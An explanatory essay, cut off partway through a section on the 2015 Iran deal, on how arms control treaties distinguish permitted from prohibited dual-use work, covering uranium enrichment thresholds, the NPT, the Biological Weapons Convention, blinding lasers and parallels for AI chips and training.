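# How treaties define restricted activities that use nearly the same technology as prohibited ones

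## Why definitions matter when lawful and banned work share a technology

Many arms control treaties have to distinguish permitted work from banned work that needs much the same equipment, materials and skills. The problem arises with industrial chemicals, rockets and, more recently, the computing behind artificial intelligence. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outward, and operators draw off gas slightly richer in uranium-235 from nearer the axis. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, where each stage feeds the next. The product can fuel a power station when it contains a few per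 cent uranium-235, and can be used in a bomb when it contains around 90 per cent.

The same equipment can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. Operators may rearrange the pipework or run the product through again to reach higher enrichment, but they need no new technology, so a treaty has to define the line between lawful and banned work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 does not draw this line clearly. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and keep a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but the text does not contain the word "enrichment". If a state builds a large enrichment plant for a civil programme, declares it and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it has broken no rule on the usual reading, even if the plant puts it within weeks of having enough material for a bomb.

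### Four legal classes

A treaty can class an activity as free, declared, restricted or prohibited. States may carry out a free activity without telling anyone, and a declared activity as they please if they report it. A restricted activity comes with conditions on the work itself, such as a limit, a licence or regular inspection, and usually has to be declared as well. The treaty bans a prohibited activity outright.

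Work related to uranium centrifuges can be unregulated, subject to declaration, restricted or banned. Nobody has to report a factory that makes ordinary steel tube, but a state that has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary inspection agreement, must declare any workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium, but only to a low level and under inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Iran, like every other party without nuclear weapons, to build a bomb.

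An activity's class also depends on which state carries it out and what that state has signed. Japan enriches uranium under IAEA inspection, and the NPT does not cap the enrichment level. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States. Negotiators therefore tend to settle the classes together. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, puts "permissions, prohibitions, or limitations" on enrichment under one heading in its list of elements for a possible treaty on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

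Treaties restrict activities close to a prohibited one mostly because the prohibited act itself comes too late to serve as a warning. A team can assemble a bomb in a small building, and the bomb already exists by the time a rival can prove it. Enrichment past an agreed ceiling happens earlier, at a plant inspectors already know, and gives other governments a definite violation to object to while they can still act. Restricting enrichment rather than banning it is also a compromise, since few states would give up reactor fuel along with weapons. The standing objection is that a state can lawfully build up trained staff, working machines and a stock of material under these limits, which gives it a head start if it decides to cheat.

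Breakout time measures that head start: how long a party would need to get from its permitted position to the prohibited result. Analysts of enrichment usually count only as far as enough material for one bomb, and leave out the work of building the device. The arithmetic is simple. Let W be the total work the prohibited result takes, S the work already stored in the party's lawful stock, R the work its plant does each month, and D the months that pass before inspectors notice a breach and governments agree on what it means. Then

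breakout time = (W − S) / R

warning = breakout time − D

In an invented example, W is 1,200 units, R is 100 units a month and the party has no stock. Breakout then takes twelve months, and a detection delay of three months leaves the others nine months' warning. If the party instead holds partly enriched material that embodies 900 of those units, breakout takes three months and the others get no warning, even though the party has added no machines. A drafter can increase the warning by capping the stock, capping the machines or requiring more frequent inspections. This calculation covers only plants that inspectors know about, not secret ones.

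### Four tests for a definition

A good definition in this field covers the activities it should, leaves out those it shouldn't cover, can be checked by a rival, and leaves enough warning before the prohibited result. Three possible clauses on enrichment show how hard it is to meet all four criteria at once.

| Draft clause | Catches | Spares | A rival can check it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
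| No enrichment for weapons | All weapons work, on paper | All civil work | Barely, since it turns on intent | Little: proof may arrive with the bomb |
| No enrichment above a set percentage | Work past the ceiling, but not a growing stock below it | Fuel for most power stations, but not for some research and ship reactors | Yes, by sampling at known plants | Depends on stock and machines |
| No enrichment at all | All enrichment | No civil enrichment; the party must import its fuel | Yes: any running centrifuge is a breach | The longest, since the party must first build a plant |

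A ban on enriching uranium for weapons covers exactly what the parties object to, but it is almost useless to an inspector. A ban on all enrichment is easy to apply, but it makes a state depend on foreign suppliers for the fuel for its nuclear power plants. A cap on the enrichment level is a compromise between the two. A state can still stockpile material enriched to just below the cap, so a percentage limit is rarely enough on its own. Lowering the cap gives other states more warning but restricts some civil users. The final number often depends less on physics than on who those users are and whether their government takes part in the negotiations.

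### Why treaties define the same thing differently

Treaties weigh these tests differently, so their definitions differ. The Trench's *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*, part of a disarmament blog's series on the same Middle East talks, links the form of a treaty's definitions to how the treaty is verified. Where inspectors must go into civilian industry, as with chemicals, negotiators base the definition on the purpose a technology serves. Where a treaty deals only with military hardware, they write long lists of technical terms. The annex of definitions to START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, defines 124 terms. Other treaties rely on a separate verification system. The NPT, for example, never defines a nuclear weapon and leaves verification to IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

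The Trench goes too far in claiming that agreements without verification do not define the arms they govern, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, yet its first article defines what it bans by purpose. The broader link between verification and definition still holds, and it makes copying definitions risky. A treaty to abolish a weapon, a treaty to cap its numbers and a rule against its spread have different aims, and a definition copied from one reflects that aim. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, relies heavily on borrowing. It leaves the weapons undefined, and for "related materials" it refers to other treaties, export-control arrangements and national control lists, so its scope can vary from one country to the next. An AI treaty that took its definition of a chip from an export rule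 would run a similar risk, because governments write export rules to decide which shipments need a licence, and such a rule need not cover chips already in a country's data centres.

The law has no single definition of "dual-use". Nuclear rules mostly contrast peaceful with non-peaceful use, while general export controls contrast civil with military use. The guidelines of supplier groups, in which exporting states coordinate their controls, add a test of intent aimed at terrorists. These three approaches can lead to different answers about the same object. For example, a reactor that drives a submarine is military, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not forbid it. India described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion, and the NPT itself has an article on peaceful applications of nuclear explosions. The European Union's 2021 export regulation widened the term to cover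 surveillance software and gave human rights abuse as a reason for control. A narrow definition is more useful to a treaty drafter, who can treat an item as dual-use if it serves both ends the treaty permits and ends it prohibits.

### Chips, training and weights

AI presents the same difficulty with different hardware. An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models. A design firm lays out its circuits, and a chip factory, or fab, prints them layer by layer onto silicon discs called wafers. Each generation of the printing technique is called a process node and has a label, such as 5 nanometres, but these labels have long ceased to be literal measurements. Workers then cut the wafer into separate chips, package them with fast memory and mount them in servers. A data centre powers, cools and links the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

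The same AI chips can be used for training or inference. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. In training, the chips repeatedly run data through the model, compare its output with the output the developers want, and adjust the weights slightly. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, without changing its weights. A data centre that serves a finished model to customers can start training a new one once its operators load different software and data, if the links between its chips are fast enough. This switch is quicker than any conversion of a centrifuge plant, and it leaves less for an inspector to look at.

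Chips are at least easy to count, because they are physical objects made in a small number of advanced fabs. They also use a great deal of electricity. NVIDIA's H100, the common yardstick (analysts state computing capacity in "H100-equivalents"), draws up to 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them therefore need about 70 megawatts before cooling, a load that is hard to hide. For these reasons, a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, would require its parties to declare large clusters of chips.

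A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for material. What enters a plant must equal what leaves it plus what remains, and a shortfall suggests theft or diversion. Copying a file creates no shortfall because the owner still has the original, and returning or deleting one copy does not show what happened to the others. Custody of weights, meaning control over where the copies are and who can use them, therefore has to rely on guarding access rather than measuring inventory. A thief still needs chips to run the model, though usually far fewer than it took to train it.

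### Where AI diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to negotiate over AI, but not yet over definitions of this kind. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. China's State Council confirmed the announcement the next day in nearly the same words, but wrote "AI" wherever the White House had written "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already led a first session.

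"Superintelligence" has usually meant a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it to mean AI in general. This ambiguity would be harmless in a press release but would cause trouble in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence would cover almost no AI systems today under the first meaning and almost all of them under the second. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

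The incident channel needs a definition first, because neither announcement specifies which incidents count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more reports and produce them earlier, but Chan's would save both governments from handling many minor ones. Either would require reporting without restricting the underlying activity.

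On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to have a board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The accord also sets no limit that a company could exceed. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An executive order issued the same day asked for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence within 60 days, by 28 November.

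Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the closest the two governments have come to a shared prohibition, but it does poorly on the four tests. "Major" is not defined. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably "involved", and no outsider could observe whether he was. There is also no agreed text to interpret. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in the written statements issued after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged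 the two countries to keep AI "under human control", a much broader phrase that does not single out military operations.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI the day after the meeting, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that he gave no details of their contents or of when the two sides would negotiate them. None of these announcements or accords defines a restricted AI activity. The rules that do separate restricted from permitted technology are export controls, which the US Commerce Department tightened on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The US imposed them unilaterally, and China, their main target, had no part in drafting them.

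## Defining a ban by purpose

A treaty can ban an activity based on its purpose, as a clause against enriching uranium for weapons would. It can also ban an object, such as a nuclear bomb, regardless of the owner's stated reason for having it. The NPT does some of both in a single article, and more than fifty years of argument about that article have shown the drawbacks of each approach.

### Where "manufacture" begins

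Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", or to seek or receive help in making them. A state that acquires a finished device breaches the article whatever it intends to do with it. But making a device takes years, and the treaty does not say at what point manufacture begins.

Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Article I, which forbids the nuclear powers to hand over weapons, and Article II. The Egyptian diplomat Shaker (2016), in a history of the negotiations, takes this condition to mean little more than respecting the bans on transferring and acquiring explosive devices. How far the right extends therefore still depends on the undefined verb in Article II. The law article *What's Intent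 Got to Do With It?* found very little official guidance on what "peaceful purposes" covers, and most of that guidance concerns what falls outside the phrase.

During the negotiations, other delegations asked the United States what "manufacture" meant. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the American answer in July 1968, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints it in full. Foster said that a comprehensive definition was not possible at the time because too many hypothetical cases could arise. He instead offered a test of purpose, under which facts indicating that an activity was aimed at acquiring an explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". His two examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components "which could only have relevance"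 to an explosive device.

Foster also listed work that the United States would not treat as a breach in itself. The list included enrichment and stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, provided both were under safeguards. It also included plutonium-fuelled power reactors, research on plutonium metal, and fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. He added that placing an activity under safeguards would not settle whether it was lawful, but would help to allay suspicion.

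A component with only one possible use is good evidence of purpose, because an inspector who finds one doesn't have to guess the government's motives. But few parts of a weapons effort have only one use. Foster's list of permitted work includes producing bomb material, usually the slowest and most expensive part, so a state could get far toward a weapon under inspection without doing anything his test would prohibit. NTI's *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs* calls this "safeguarded proliferation" and argues for agreed criteria to limit it. Foster's statement also represented one government's view, and the treaty's other parties never adopted it as a definition.

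The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adds "develop" to the list of forbidden acts, which extends the ban to an earlier stage of the work. Prohibited work is still difficult to distinguish from permitted work. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on developing, producing, manufacturing, or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons* interprets prohibited development by what the activities are intended to achieve, and at earlier stages there is less to judge by besides intention.

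### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The NPT's drafters rejected a purpose test for finished nuclear explosives. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas. But a device that can move a hillside can also destroy a city, and nobody could name a technical feature that would distinguish civil devices from military ones. Article II therefore covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons.

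The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states signed in 1967, defines a nuclear weapon partly by "characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes", and it allows peaceful explosions. Brazil and Argentina interpreted this as allowing them to develop their own nuclear explosives for civil use. The United States replied that every nuclear explosive has those characteristics, so the treaty would not allow them to develop any until someone invented one without them.

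Shaker records that Brazil also tried twice during the NPT talks, in October 1967 and February 1968, to write into Article IV a right for every party to develop nuclear explosives for civil use. Both attempts failed. To compensate the states that gave up this right, the preamble promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including by-products of the nuclear powers' work on explosives. Article V promises them access to the benefits of peaceful explosions. Several delegations doubted that they were losing much. Sweden told the conference that its reactor research did not need knowledge gained from making weapons, and Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, had said that the industrial spin-off was close to nothing.

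The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on nuclear explosives for any purpose deprived legitimate users of almost nothing. The United States abandoned its programme of peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1970s, the Soviet Union carried out its last one in 1988, and no state has ever used the promise in Article V to share their benefits. A ban on enrichment would deprive legitimate users of much more.

India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. It had not joined the NPT, so Article II did not bind it. But the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised both countries that it would use these only for peaceful purposes. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned in 1971 that his government would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian material in an explosive. After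 the test, India replied that the explosion was peaceful, and the supply agreements contained no definition of peaceful purposes that excluded it.

In response, exporters stopped relying on the word "peaceful". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Seven supplier states began meeting in London in 1975, and the guidelines they published in 1978 required buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

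Outsiders continued to misread India's purpose for years. A National Academies study, reviewing the two decades after China's first nuclear test in 1964, observed that India had stressed the "peaceful" purpose of its explosion and had apparently discontinued an active weapons programme. Raja Ramanna, who had led the team behind the 1974 test, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India tested weapons openly the next year. South Africa's weapons programme had also begun as research on peaceful explosives, in the early 1970s. Even a government that is honest about its purpose at first can later change its mind, and its engineers will still have the knowledge they gained from the earlier work.

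### The Biological Weapons Convention

Hospitals, vaccine makers and veterinary laboratories all handle dangerous microbes, so negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, could not ban these microbes for every purpose. Article I instead forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. Its second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

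This is the original general purpose criterion, a rule that bans every item of a kind unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. The holder must be able to justify what the agent is and how much of it there is, both of which an outsider might observe. A state that holds a few vials of a pathogen for vaccine research can explain them, but it would find it hard to explain tonnes. Because the wording does not list agents, it covered organisms made by genetic engineering without amendment, and successive review conferences have confirmed that reading.

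The convention gives no figure for any agent, though, and has no inspectors to apply one. Parties can consult each other, and a party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Talks on a verification protocol ran from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. (The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, combines a similar purpose test with lists, quantities and inspection.)

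The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the BWC's official texts, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Investigators who reached Sverdlovsk that year traced the victims to a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

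The convention's definition was adequate to condemn Biopreparat's work, which plainly violated Article I, but outsiders had no way to inspect its sites. The civil cover worked because the convention permits civil work of the same general kind, and without numerical limits or declarations, a large plant was not in itself a breach. Suspicion continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Arms Control Today (2005) reported a State Department charge that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive [biological weapons] program in violation of the convention".

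Defensive research raises a different problem, because states may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the treaty allows the work. The word "protective" lets a state hold dangerous agents to test vaccines and detectors. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet-designed biological bomblet, with no agent inside, to learn how the original would perform. Critics pointed out that the exception for protective work appears only in the paragraph on agents, not in the one on weapons. The government's defenders answered that a copy made to study a threat is not "designed" for hostile purposes. Both readings fit the text, and the United States would probably have favored the critics' reading if another country had built the bomblet.

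Russia has made similar accusations in return. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US compliance report recorded Russian claims of "double purpose" research at the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, and complaints about patents registered in the United States. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaint procedure to take allegations about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council. The Council's vote on whether to investigate did not establish what any laboratory was for. Only China voted with Russia in favor; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

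### Lasers "specifically designed" to blind

The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, an addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, uses a narrower purpose test. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed", as their only combat function or as one of several, to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It still allows the lasers that armies already used to measure distances and guide bombs, although these can injure someone who looks into the beam. The ban does not cover blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use of lasers, including use against optical equipment, but states must take feasible precautions to avoid it. The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200 on a standard eye chart using both eyes.

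The test depends on the intent of the people who designed the laser rather than that of the soldier who fires it. The designers' intent can be checked against specifications, test records and sales brochures, which are better evidence than a guess about motives and do not change when a new government takes office. However, the test also narrows the ban. Someone who deliberately points a rangefinder at an enemy's eyes is not using a weapon designed to blind, although he may well breach the duty to take precautions. A manufacturer can describe its product as a tool for disabling gunsights. Lasers meant to cause only temporary dazzle remain lawful, and the protocol does not forbid anyone to develop or build the banned kind.

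Even so, no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers on any scale since 1995. The wording is probably only part of the reason. Governments also agreed to the ban before their armed forces depended on the weapon, and they kept the lasers they needed.

### Reading purpose from a pattern of facts

Purpose tests cover new technology without amendment and leave few technical loopholes. But inspectors cannot observe intent. Defenders of the approach reply that courts infer intent from conduct every day, and that a weapons programme involves so many activities that together they will reveal its purpose, even if no single one does.

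The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) applied this reasoning to the NPT, and for the first time made separate findings on each article. A breach of Article III, which requires safeguards, might be simple error, but a breach of Article II is always wilful. Kerr (2009), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, gives the department's five signs of an Article II breach:

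- undeclared nuclear facilities;
- buying patterns that do not fit a civil programme, such as front companies and false end-use papers;
- security beyond what a civil site needs;
- safeguards violations that suggest deliberate deception;
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal of sense for weapons.

The department concluded from such signs that Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons in violation of Article II. Kerr notes that not all experts accept that a state's apparent intentions can establish a breach.

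Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) tried to make the inference more systematic in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The IAEA already checks whether a state's declarations are complete and correct. The Carnegie group added three questions. Does each activity suit its stated purpose in scale, timing and cost? Do separate activities fit together as the parts of a weapons programme would? Does the whole resemble a genuine civil programme, with a safety regulator and arrangements for liability?

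If a programme lacks activities that genuine programmes include, their absence is evidence about its purpose. An enrichment plant that supposedly serves power stations looks odd if the country cannot turn the product into fuel. A space programme with no network of ground stations to receive satellite signals may be a missile programme. The group coded activities green, yellow or red, with enrichment in yellow, and found that individual signs were rarely decisive. It also looked for signs outside the nuclear industry, such as military units training to store and maintain nuclear weapons, because armies often begin such preparations years before they have a bomb.

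The framework was a proof of concept meant to start conversations with a government rather than to justify punishing one, so its developers accepted a higher rate of false alarms. A treaty that attached sanctions to the same indicators would need a stricter standard of proof and would detect fewer violations. The developers also withheld some indicators so that a proliferator could not avoid them. If a treaty did the same, an accused state could hardly defend itself against indicators it was not allowed to see.

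Inferring a programme's purpose from its purchases went badly wrong in Iraq. In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that most of the agencies thought were for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November and looked at the same purchases, but they could also visit factories and other sites and examine documents. In March 2003 they reported that the tubes were probably for rockets and that they had found no sign of a revived programme. Searches after the invasion confirmed their view.

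Some other cases became clear because the government confessed. According to the US State Department, North Korea admitted a secret enrichment programme to an American delegation in October 2002, and Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. Iran never confessed, but there the pattern did eventually support a conclusion. An exile group exposed undeclared facilities in August 2002. A US intelligence estimate of 2007 judged that Iranian military bodies had been working on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that before the end of 2003 Iran had had an organisational structure suitable for coordinating such work. As in the Soviet case, about thirteen years passed between the first public evidence and an official finding, which is too long to give other governments any warning.

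The finding also did not settle the legal question. The Congressional Research Service explains that the NPT has no mechanism for deciding that a party has violated it, and that the Security Council has never declared Iran in breach of the treaty. The State Department called the issues behind its 2005 finding "unresolved" in 2010 and "resolved" in 2016, after the nuclear deal, although the evidence of weapons work before 2003 had grown stronger. The IAEA could not settle the question either, because its legal authority to investigate weapons work is limited "absent some nexus to nuclear material". The Security Council acted against Iran from 2006, after the IAEA's board had found breaches of Iran's safeguards agreement. These included unreported imports and experiments, which inspectors could prove without proving what the material was for.

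Even this method depends on access, and the IAEA has carried out almost no safeguards work in Iran since the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026. In June it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran held or where it was. The US intelligence community said in its 2024 threat assessment that Iran was not doing the key work needed for "a testable nuclear device". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that other assessments the intelligence community issued in 2024 and 2025 omit that statement, and that Iran may now be doing some of the work.

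## Setting a number on uranium enrichment

Inspectors can send a small sample of a plant's product to a laboratory, which can measure its enrichment (the share of uranium-235) to within a fraction of a per cent. The result doesn't depend on what the government says the uranium is for, so a limit written as a percentage avoids most of the argument about purpose. Negotiators still have to choose the percentage, and there is no obvious physical threshold because uranium becomes more useful for weapons gradually as enrichment rises.

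### Most of the work comes early

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium as feed and divides it into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of waste, called tails. Let f, p and t be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. All the uranium that goes in must come out, so

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

T = F − P

The separative work is

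work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a batch becomes purer in either one.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and 0.3 per cent is a common choice for the tails. On those figures, one kilogram of product at 3.67 per cent, the highest level the 2015 deal allowed Iran, needs 8.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 7.2 kilograms of tails. The separative work is 3.03 for the product plus 41.55 for the tails minus 39.92 for the feed, or about 4.66 units. A kilogram at 90 per cent takes 192.9 units, about 41 times as much.

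But the two kilograms contain very different amounts of uranium-235, which is what a bomb-maker needs. Dividing each figure by its enrichment gives the work per kilogram of uranium-235: 127 units at 3.67 per cent and 214 at 90 per cent. Making the reactor fuel therefore takes 59 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

The last column below applies the breakout formula to a hypothetical plant that would need twelve months to enrich natural uranium into enough 90 per cent material for one bomb. It assumes the party already holds enough uranium at the level shown.

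| Enrichment | Work per kg of product | Work per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 90% | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| 1.5% | 0.92 | 62 | 29% | 8.6 months |
| 3.67% | 4.66 | 127 | 59% | 4.9 months |
| 10% | 17.3 | 173 | 81% | 2.3 months |
| 20% | 38.3 | 192 | 89% | 1.3 months |
| 60% | 125.4 | 209 | 97.5% | 9 days |
| 90% | 192.9 | 214 | 100% | None |

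Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early in the process because natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for every kilogram of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent uranium-235, only 26 of those 140 kilograms remain. At 20 per cent, four remain, and at 60 per cent, less than one. A plant that makes ordinary power-station fuel therefore routinely removes most of the uranium-238.

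If other governments need three months to notice a breach and agree on what it means, a sufficient stock at 3.67 per cent leaves them about two months' warning, and one at 20 per cent leaves none. Going from 20 to 60 per cent saves a cheater only about another month, but it removes the last weeks in which anyone could react. (A cap on the computing in one AI training run has a similar weakness if a developer can start from an already trained model.) These times are approximate, since a party with plenty of feed can save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste.

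### The lines now in use

The best-known threshold, 20 per cent, separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Exporters ask the buyer of an enrichment plant to agree not to enrich above it without the exporter's consent, and regulators use it to decide how heavily a site must guard its material. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) traced its history in *Science*. In 1954 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied which enrichment levels could be used in weapons for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to export research reactors. The commission concluded that uranium below 10 per cent was unusable in weapons in any quantity, and that uranium between 10 and 20 per cent was of "weapon significance" if there was enough of it.

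The commission allowed exports up to 20 per cent anyway, provided the quantities stayed small, partly because lower enrichment would have made the reactors more expensive. Later American security rules kept the 20 per cent line but dropped the condition about quantity, for reasons that remain classified. The line began as a compromise between weapons physics and the cost of reactors, but generations of nuclear professionals came to treat it as the minimum enrichment physically needed for a bomb.

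The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one explosive device. This is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, and 8 kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA uses these figures to plan inspections, since they indicate how large a loss its accounting has to be able to detect. They are not legal limits, and a state may lawfully hold thousands of significant quantities. Critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled weapons team could build a device with less.

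How quickly inspectors should detect a loss also depends on how much work the material needs before it could go into a weapon. *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* describes "direct-use" material as usable in a weapon without reprocessing or further enrichment, and "indirect-use" material as needing enrichment or time in a reactor first. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh direct-use material within a month, and of indirect-use material within a year. A year is too long for a state that owns a large enrichment plant. The invented plant above could turn reactor fuel into bomb material in less than half that time, and in practice inspectors visit enrichment plants far more often than once a year. Besides enrichment, an Australian government paper, DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, lists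 the degree of processing, strategic value and radiation level as properties that matter.

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, uses a description rather than a number to define where full safeguards begin. It exempts mining and ore processing. A mine handles huge volumes of low-grade rock, and weighing the uranium in it to the kilogram would cost a great deal and reveal little. Under paragraph 34(c), quoted by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, full accounting starts once a producer has material pure enough to be "suitable for fuel fabrication" or enrichment and moves it on to the next plant or process stage. But "suitable" depends on what a conversion plant can accept, and some mills now produce concentrate much purer than the drafters had in mind. In 2003 the IAEA began to apply the clause at an earlier stage of processing, without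 any change to the text.

Paragraph 14 of the same model agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not forbid, which in practice means submarine reactors. The state has to keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, confirm that it will not use the material in explosives, and put it back under safeguards once it returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has a say over timing and procedure, but it cannot veto the military activity or demand classified details about it.

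No state is known to have withdrawn material this way, although Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s. Australia plans to acquire submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and Brazil is developing one that would run on low-enriched uranium from its own plants. Judged by enrichment level alone, Australia would be the greater concern, but it has promised not to enrich uranium and expects to receive its fuel in sealed units, while Brazil can already enrich. Iranian officials have several times cited ship propulsion as a reason to enrich to higher levels. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, lists such exemptions among the trends that could make peaceful programmes harder to tell from weapons programmes.

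### Five limits in the 2015 Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, combined several numerical limits. American negotiators first set a goal of keeping breakout time to at least one year for about the first decade, up from the two or three months that officials estimated at the time. They then looked for a set of limits that would achieve it.

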